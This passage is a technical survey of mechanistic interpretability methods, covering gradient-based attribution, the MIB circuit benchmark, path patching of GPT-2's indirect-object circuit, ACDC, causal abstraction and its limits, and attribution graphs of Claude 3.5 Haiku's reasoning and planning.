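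EAP-IG was better than EAP at picking out roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its ranking of all edges was worse than EAP's, and its estimates were not consistently closer in size to the exact effects.

### Two positions with the same information

AtP\* aims to match exact patching, but exact patching can also miss important effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The head outputs 1. If either the first or the second position's attention score is removed, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the output is still 1. If both are removed, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

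The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_k$ be the attention weights and $g_k$ the slope of the output $z$ with respect to each weight. Then the slope for the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

The first two positions have equal slopes $g$, so their difference is zero, and the third has no weight. The queries, keys and everything else that helped produce the attention scores therefore get no attribution through those scores. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. In real models the weights are never exactly zero, so the gradient is tiny but nonzero. For scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient for each of the first two scores is 0.0045.

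Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the scores by a number greater than 1. Dividing by 2 gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the formula now yields 0.030 for each of the first two scores, more than six times the earlier value. The gradient increases because the third position, whose value differs, now has more weight.

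GIM also borrows AttnLRP's rules for normalisation layers and products. The paper justifies halving the gradient at products with an example in which an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15. Their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes all of it. Gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and once through the key.

Edin and colleagues say that two positions should both get credit even if neither is necessary. They cite Judea Pearl's example of two soldiers who shoot a prisoner when either shot would have been fatal. The prisoner would still have died if one soldier had held fire, but both are responsible. They would give no credit to a backup head that starts to contribute only after an intervention. GIM's scores will therefore differ by design from the effects of single exact patches, because GIM estimates the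 effect of changing several attention scores together.

The researchers chose the temperature adjustment by trial and error, and they acknowledge they can't prove that it works by correcting self-repair. It improved token scores for most models they tried but sometimes worsened them for Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and they found no explanation for this.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025, each new method came with its own tasks and measure of success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare methods on the same tasks and with the same measures. Its circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The models complete sentences like the one about John and Mary, add and subtract, and answer school science questions and multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object. Every prompt has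 a fixed counterfactual prompt for patching.

A method ranks the edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, replaces the rest with values from the counterfactual prompt, and measures the logit difference $m$. It repeats this for larger circuits, up to the full model. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Plotting $f$ against circuit size gives a curve and two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and 0 is best.

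A circuit that leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does. This raises the CPR above 1 but counts as an error under the CMD. Researchers usually rank components by signed score for the CPR and by absolute score for the CMD, so the two metrics can describe different circuits.

The table gives results for the sentences about two names. Most come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark. The CMD for exact patching comes from Mueller and colleagues. The ensemble, a competition entry, averages three gradient estimates and a learned selection of edges.

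| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

EAP-IG had the best average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Exact patching, which the gradient methods are supposed to approximate, did far worse than EAP-IG on Qwen. It also did worse on a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, where a method scores 1 if it ranks every true edge above every other edge. Exact patching scored 0.28, random numbers 0.44 and EAP-IG 0.71.

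Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of this. They also point to a deeper limitation, which is that exact patching measures the effect of replacing one edge while all the others stay intact, but a circuit test replaces thousands together.

### Training an order of importance

Mask learning addresses that limitation by testing many replacements at once. It gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its own output it keeps, and the counterfactual value makes up the rest. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. The strength of the penalty takes a lot of tuning, and finding circuits of several sizes requires training several masks.

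In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, replaced the penalty with a budget that changes at every training step. The method learns one score $s_i$ per component, starting from zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and the number of components minus 1.
2. Find the constant $c$ for which the mask values $\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c)$ add up to $k$.
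3. Run the model with each component's output set to $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its counterfactual value.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to favour the original answer.

With three components and scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so each circuit contains the smaller ones, and a single training run ranks the components for all sizes. In the researchers' comparison, training separate masks for the different sizes took about 50 times as much compute and gave worse results.

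Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient in the method's first training step is gradient times input, computed in the partly masked model. After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a weighted form of integrated gradients. Further training can then correct these estimates by running the model with many components partly replaced. Arora and colleagues add that the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods doesn't apply, because this method learns only a ranking and trains directly for the user's chosen goal.

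On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution reached an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

Arora and colleagues warn that the CPR has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. They also warn that it favours large circuits, because half of the area lies between circuits with 50% of the components and the full model. Adding components in random order yields about 0.25 in that range alone, because the circuit eventually includes everything.

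A CPR of 5.6 also means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right answer over the wrong one by several times the full model's margin, which is far from faithfulness in the ordinary sense. Their CMD would have to be at least 4.6, worse than the roughly 0.7 that random circuits score. This is expected, since the training maximises the logit difference. The leaderboard result is therefore strong evidence that the method finds components that promote the right answer, but weak evidence that its circuits behave like the model.

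The researchers propose a second measure, compactness, which avoids both flaws. It counts how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. On this measure, the lead mostly disappears. Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component, such as neurons, heads or edges. Choosing small budgets more often during training put Matryoshka Attribution ahead but lowered its CPR.

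Results on other tasks are better evidence that the order reflects something in the model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the same two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked highly in separate training runs on subtraction, addition and a task about months. Earlier work on arithmetic had identified both heads.

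## Circuits and the paths between components

A ranking of heads and MLP blocks shows which of them an answer depends on, but it doesn't show how they work together. If removing either of two heads spoils the answer, the later head may be reading what the earlier one wrote, or each may be writing to the output independently. The ranking is the same in both cases. A circuit adds the routes by which one component's output reaches another.

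### Where a head looks and what it moves

Researchers can study connections separately because the residual stream is a sum, so each earlier component adds its own term to a later head's input. The heads within a layer also add separate terms. Transformers are usually described as concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own matrix and adding the products.

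A head's weight on position $j$, seen from position $i$, depends on a score. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, this score is

$$\text{score}_{ij} = h_i\, W_{QK}\, h_j^{\top}$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head in three ways: through the query at $i$, through the key at $j$, or through the content that the head copies from $j$ by means of $W_{OV}$. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the head looks, and V-composition changes what it moves.

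The main example from Elhage and colleagues is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", "Dursley" consists of the tokens "Durs" and "ley". A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the state at "ley" contains a record of "Durs". When the model reaches the second "Durs", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "ley" and copies it, making "ley" the likely next token. This is K-composition because the early head changed the induction head's key. Among the small attention-only models in the study, induction heads developed only in those with at least two layers.

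Multiplying one component's output weights by a later component's input weights shows how strongly the later component could read the earlier one's output. An experiment is needed to determine whether it does so on a particular prompt.

### Changing one connection at a time

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component at once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching, which changes what a single receiver gets from a single sender:

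1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the changed prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what the receiver's query, key or value would now be.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

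The change in the final logit difference measures the importance of that connection.

In the cancelling network, patching the whole head shows no effect, but changing only what the output receives directly from the head reveals its contribution. Wang and colleagues' version would still miss this contribution because it recomputes the MLP blocks in step 2, and so counts a route through them as part of the direct connection.

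### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the task with two names, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference is 3.56. For the changed prompts, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which keeps the grammar but leaves no single right answer.

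They worked backward from the logits. Patching the connection from each head to the output identified a few heads in the last layers that raise the logit of "Mary". The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those heads' queries, then for the heads that influence the new ones, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads out of 144:

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends to | What it passes on |
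|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns attention away from "John" |
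| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | mostly the names | a name, mainly when the name movers are missing |

All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. The previous-token heads change the induction heads' keys. The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the values that the S-inhibition heads copy, and the S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. A list of important heads would include both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but it would not show that the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend.

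The S-inhibition heads could pass on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the position, the name or both had changed. A simple formula fitted the resulting logit differences, with an average error of 7% of the normal difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

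Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal points to the original place and −1 if it points to the other name's place, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. When the position was reversed and the name was unchanged, the model's output favored "John", with a measured difference of −0.99. A token score for "John" could not have separated the two signals, because both come from that word.

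### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over the three-name sentences. The remaining heads preserved 87% of the logit difference. This tests the circuit's faithfulness, but an incomplete circuit can easily pass. If a model has two parallel mechanisms and either is enough to do the task, a circuit containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful.

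The test of completeness therefore damages the circuit and the model in the same way. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. For every $K$, the gap

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. With two parallel mechanisms, removing the known one destroys the circuit's performance while the model carries on with the other, so the gap is large. Minimality guards against padding. For every head in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ such that removing the head as well, once $K$ is gone, clearly changes the result.

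The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads moved the logit difference by little more than 1% of its normal value. It also passed the completeness test for random sets and whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference, so the circuit is still missing parts of the mechanism.

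A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers came closer to the full model's performance than the circuit that included them, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46. But it failed the completeness test even for random sets, so anyone who had measured only faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. Because the mechanism depends on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" too. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence for the role of duplicate detection, though the researchers concede that people could have found such sentences without the circuit.

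The account covers only attention heads and leaves the contribution of the MLP blocks unexplained. Removing any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

### Automating the search

The search for the IOI circuit took many rounds of patching by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with ACDC. The researcher chooses a task, a set of corrupted prompts, a level of detail and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works from the output back to the input:

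1. Start with all connections in place.
2. At the component nearest the output, replace what arrives through one incoming connection with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.
4. If the divergence has grown by less than $\tau$, remove the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the other incoming connections, then move on to the next component.

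With $\tau = 0.1$, the algorithm removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence from 0.02 to 0.05, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence from 0.05 to 0.40. The threshold limits the increase at each step, not the total, so many small increases can add up. The order of testing can also affect which connections remain. If either of two connections is enough, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first, and the other then looks essential.

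One of the test tasks used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

The results depended heavily on the settings. The table shows how well ACDC separated the connections in known circuits from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last two tasks use tiny transformers that researchers built to carry out a known algorithm.

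| Task | Corrupted values, KL divergence | Corrupted values, task's own metric | Zeros, task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Greater than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Counting proportions | – | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reversing a list | – | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Replacing values with zeros gave perfect results on the two artificial models but results at or below chance on two of the three language tasks. No setting was best in every case, and someone studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to test the settings against. ACDC also missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. Conmy and colleagues add that the circuits found by hand, which were used to judge the results, are not fully reliable.

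### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

With the methods so far, researchers find a circuit and then have to work out what it computes. In causal abstraction, the researcher starts by writing down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then says where in the network each variable should be and checks whether changing it there has the effect expected from the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm for $2x_1 + x_2$ has a variable $v$ that equals $x_1$, and the hypothesis is that the network stores $v$ in the first coordinate of the last position after layer 1. The base input is (1, 1) and the source input is (3, 1). In the algorithm, setting $v$ to its source value gives $2 \cdot 3 + 1 = 7$. In Network A, which copies and then doubles, putting the source run's coordinate into the base run also gives 7. In Network B, which doubles and then copies, that coordinate is 0 in both runs, so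 the output stays at 3 and the hypothesis fails. The swap also gives 7 in Network C, so it doesn't show whether the network has already doubled $x_1$, and neither does an ordinary patch of the whole state.

In real models, a variable is usually spread over many coordinates. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rearranges the state $h$ so that the variable occupies a few coordinates:

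$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer. Distributed alignment search trains $\phi$, usually a rotation, to raise this share.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be this simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it. They assume that there are countably many possible inputs, that every hidden state still identifies its input, that some state at each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. The idea is that a swap usually creates a combination of values that no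 real input produces, so the map can send it to any hidden state, including one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The network then only has to produce the output, because the map carries out the algorithm's steps.

The theorem assumes a network that can do the task, but their experiments also included networks that cannot. On IOI sentences, they tested an algorithm whose variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps were nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

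That last result supports one reply, which is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction as an account of what it means to carry out a computation, and notes that whether a system counts as doing so depends on which operations the researcher allows. According to the paper, no causal variable with a non-linear representation was known in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks have them. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear representations in neural networks strong. If they are right, a linear test would miss some real variables.

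Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem shows a perfect map exists, in a form of extreme overfitting, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In one of their tests, on a small network that compares vectors, even the flexible map's score stayed at about 50% for one algorithm. But the perfect scores on random language models came from examples held out from training, so a held-out test of the same kind is not enough protection.

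*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were safer but failed on tasks that needed more flexible maps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under every intervention does not show where the network represents a variable. To show that, the researcher has to assign each variable its own block of the network.

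### Counting the explanations that fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also counts the rival explanations that passed the usual tests for a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Of its possible circuits, 85 performed the task perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange test.

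The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when one network was trained on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are large and learn many tasks, so by these trends their size would raise the number of circuits and their many tasks would lower it. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

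The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The network is still far from a language model, but the result makes it hard to assume that the problem disappears with scale.

### Different prompts, different circuits

A model may compute the same kind of answer differently on different prompts, and averaging over prompts hides these differences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++.

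For each head that attends strongly to some position, ACC++ splits the hidden states into the outputs of earlier components, then splits each output along the directions that the head's $W_{QK}$ responds to. It scores these pieces with integrated gradients and removes the highest-scoring ones until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the connections, and the method repeats the procedure for any earlier heads that produced them. It needs one run of the model and no second prompt.

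On IOI sentences, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clear groups, one for prompts where the right name comes first, as in "Mary and John … John gave", and one for prompts where it comes second. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended instead on wording, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then".

Many connections were the same in both of GPT-2's groups, but one of the main name movers received markedly different signals. When the right name came second, several earlier heads had marked it with a feature that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover used that feature to find the name. When the right name came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders, so their circuit includes this head and its role but doesn't show that it finds the name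 differently in each order.

The labels are less certain than the groups. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and judge the labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test of whether the label meant anything. ACC++ explains why heads attend where they do, but it does not trace what led an MLP block to produce its output.

### Testing against a network that has learned nothing

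In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested so many points in the brain that some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a deeper version of the same problem. Feature attribution, probes, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

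The paper gives two reasons why several explanations can fit. Methods that only predict, such as probes, don't narrow the explanations enough, because many models fit the same data. Causal methods can also support several explanations, because a network often contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own. Limiting the kinds of explanation allowed helps with the predictive methods, and more varied interventions help with the causal ones.

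It mainly proposes testing every finding against an explicit alternative, by running the same analysis on the trained network and on comparison networks that lack the supposed mechanism. These might have random weights, one reset block or only partial training. If the trained network scores higher than each of 20 random versions, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Conmy and colleagues had run an early test of this kind. Every method they compared, including ACDC, found circuits that matched the original model better in trained networks than in networks with scrambled weights, but two of the other methods also had some success on the scrambled networks.

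Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and all 45,543 explanations of the XOR network might pass it. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer and which kinds of explanation they considered. If several explanations fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

Some philosophers and researchers would accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model's behaviour, so a unique answer matters less to them. Those who want to know which algorithm a network runs need evidence that rules out the alternatives. For the IOI circuit, that would mean testing it against rival circuits on prompts with each order of the names, using interventions for which the circuits predict different outputs.

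## Attribution graphs built from learned features

The circuit that finds the right name in GPT-2 small does not explain what the MLP blocks do, and most circuit methods treat a whole block as one component. A block is too coarse a unit to show a step such as identifying the state Dallas is in, because each block does many unrelated jobs. Neurons are smaller units, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

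In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network whose units, called features, are easier to label than the original model's neurons. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output.

### A substitute for the MLP blocks

Researchers train a transcoder to compute an MLP block's output from the block's input, using only a few active features at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block in that layer and in every later one. If $x^{(l)}$ is the state that the features at layer $l$ read, their activations and the reconstructed MLP output are

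$$a^{(l)} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(l)} x^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)} a^{(k)}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ and the real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features:

$$\lambda \sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert w_i \rVert\, a_i\big)$$

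Here $w_i$ is the vector formed by joining all the output weights of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are hyperparameters. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the largest transcoder for the small model and 235 in the largest for Haiku. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

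Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure. Errors also build up, because a wrong output in one layer changes the inputs to features in later layers.

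### Building the graph

A replacement that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it to each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the divisors in its normalisation layers and its MLP outputs.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstructed one.
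3. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.
4. Compute the effect of each active feature on each later feature and on the logits.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Change features in the original model to test the mechanism that the remaining graph suggests.

The error terms make the adjusted replacement model match the original model exactly on this prompt. This match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

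After step 3, the thresholds of the features are the only nonlinear operations left. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} \big(w_{\text{dec},s}^{(l_s \to l)}\big)^{\top} J_{l \to l_t}\, w_{\text{enc},t}$$

For each unit of activation, the source writes the vector $w_{\text{dec},s}^{(l_s \to l)}$ at layer $l$. The target responds to the direction $w_{\text{enc},t}$. The Jacobian $J$ maps the source's output to the target's layer and position, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It excludes the MLP blocks because the features that replace them have their own connections.

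This is gradient times input again, an activation multiplied by a derivative. It is exact here because everything between two features is linear. The connections into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and writes at two layers, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the target's input through one layer and 0.2 through the other. The connection's strength is $3 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 2.1$. If the only other contributions are −0.5 from another feature and 0.4 from an error term, the target's input is 2.0.

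Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, the method takes absolute values and scales the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths. With the shares in a matrix $P$, the sum over paths of every length is

$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

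For example, an output might receive 75% of its input from one feature and 25% from an error term, and the feature might receive 80% from a token and 20% from another error term. The token's influence on the output is then $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, and the error terms account for the other 0.4. Ameisen and colleagues call the total influence of the tokens the replacement score. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

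Taking absolute values also keeps contributions that cancel. In the cancelling network, where a head copies $x_1$ and an MLP block subtracts it, both paths would stay in the graph even though their contributions add up to zero.

Pruning typically removes nine tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, then group similar features by hand.

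### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A high token score for "Dallas" would not show whether the model had memorised this answer or first identified Texas.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capitals group both feed a group that promotes "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside these two steps, so the model doesn't rely on Texas alone.

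The researchers then tested these groups in Haiku itself by setting a group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but hardly affected the capitals group, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group for the word "capital" weakened the capitals group and left the Texas group largely unchanged. Inhibiting the capitals group led the model to give completions that were not capitals.

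Finally, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if Haiku only looked up a memorised answer for Dallas. Swaps to places that were not US states needed stronger activation.

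Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The researchers apply each change over a range of layers and hold the activations in that range at the altered values, so direct effects inside the range have to match the graph, whatever the original model does. Changes in the model's answer don't have this problem, so Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important evidence.

### Addition by parallel routes

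Ameisen and colleagues examined how Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". One route estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. The two combine to give 95. Inhibiting the features for the final digit 6 changed the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91.

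The graph also contains features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, and simple algebra shows why the model needs something like them. When a feature reads two numbers $x$ and $y$ that earlier layers have only copied, its input is a sum $g(x) + h(y)$. Therefore

$$[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, but it can with an intermediate layer of features.

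### Planning in larger and smaller models

Some features represent words that the model has not yet written. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features there changed the probability of the final word, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

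Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They set two conditions. First, an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. A representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is" would not meet the second condition, since "is" comes next whatever the capital.

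A simple test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "a" or "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle-sized models got better with size, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Even models that often wrote the wrong article had features for the planned word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these features affected the output. Setting them to zero made the models worse on sentences that needed "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved the sentences the models had got wrong. Boosting random features did not help. Zeroing or boosting the planning features had little effect where "a" was right, probably because the models tend to predict "a" anyway. The effects were much weaker when they froze all other features, so that the planning features could affect the output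 only directly. The plan for "accountant" therefore works largely through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

Longer plans were rare. The larger models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme and often identified the rhyme in advance, but even they seldom chose the earlier words of the line to lead up to it. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in prose, both kinds of planning increased with size, and forward planning developed faster. The results cover one model family and don't reproduce the long-range planning seen in Haiku's poems.

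### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

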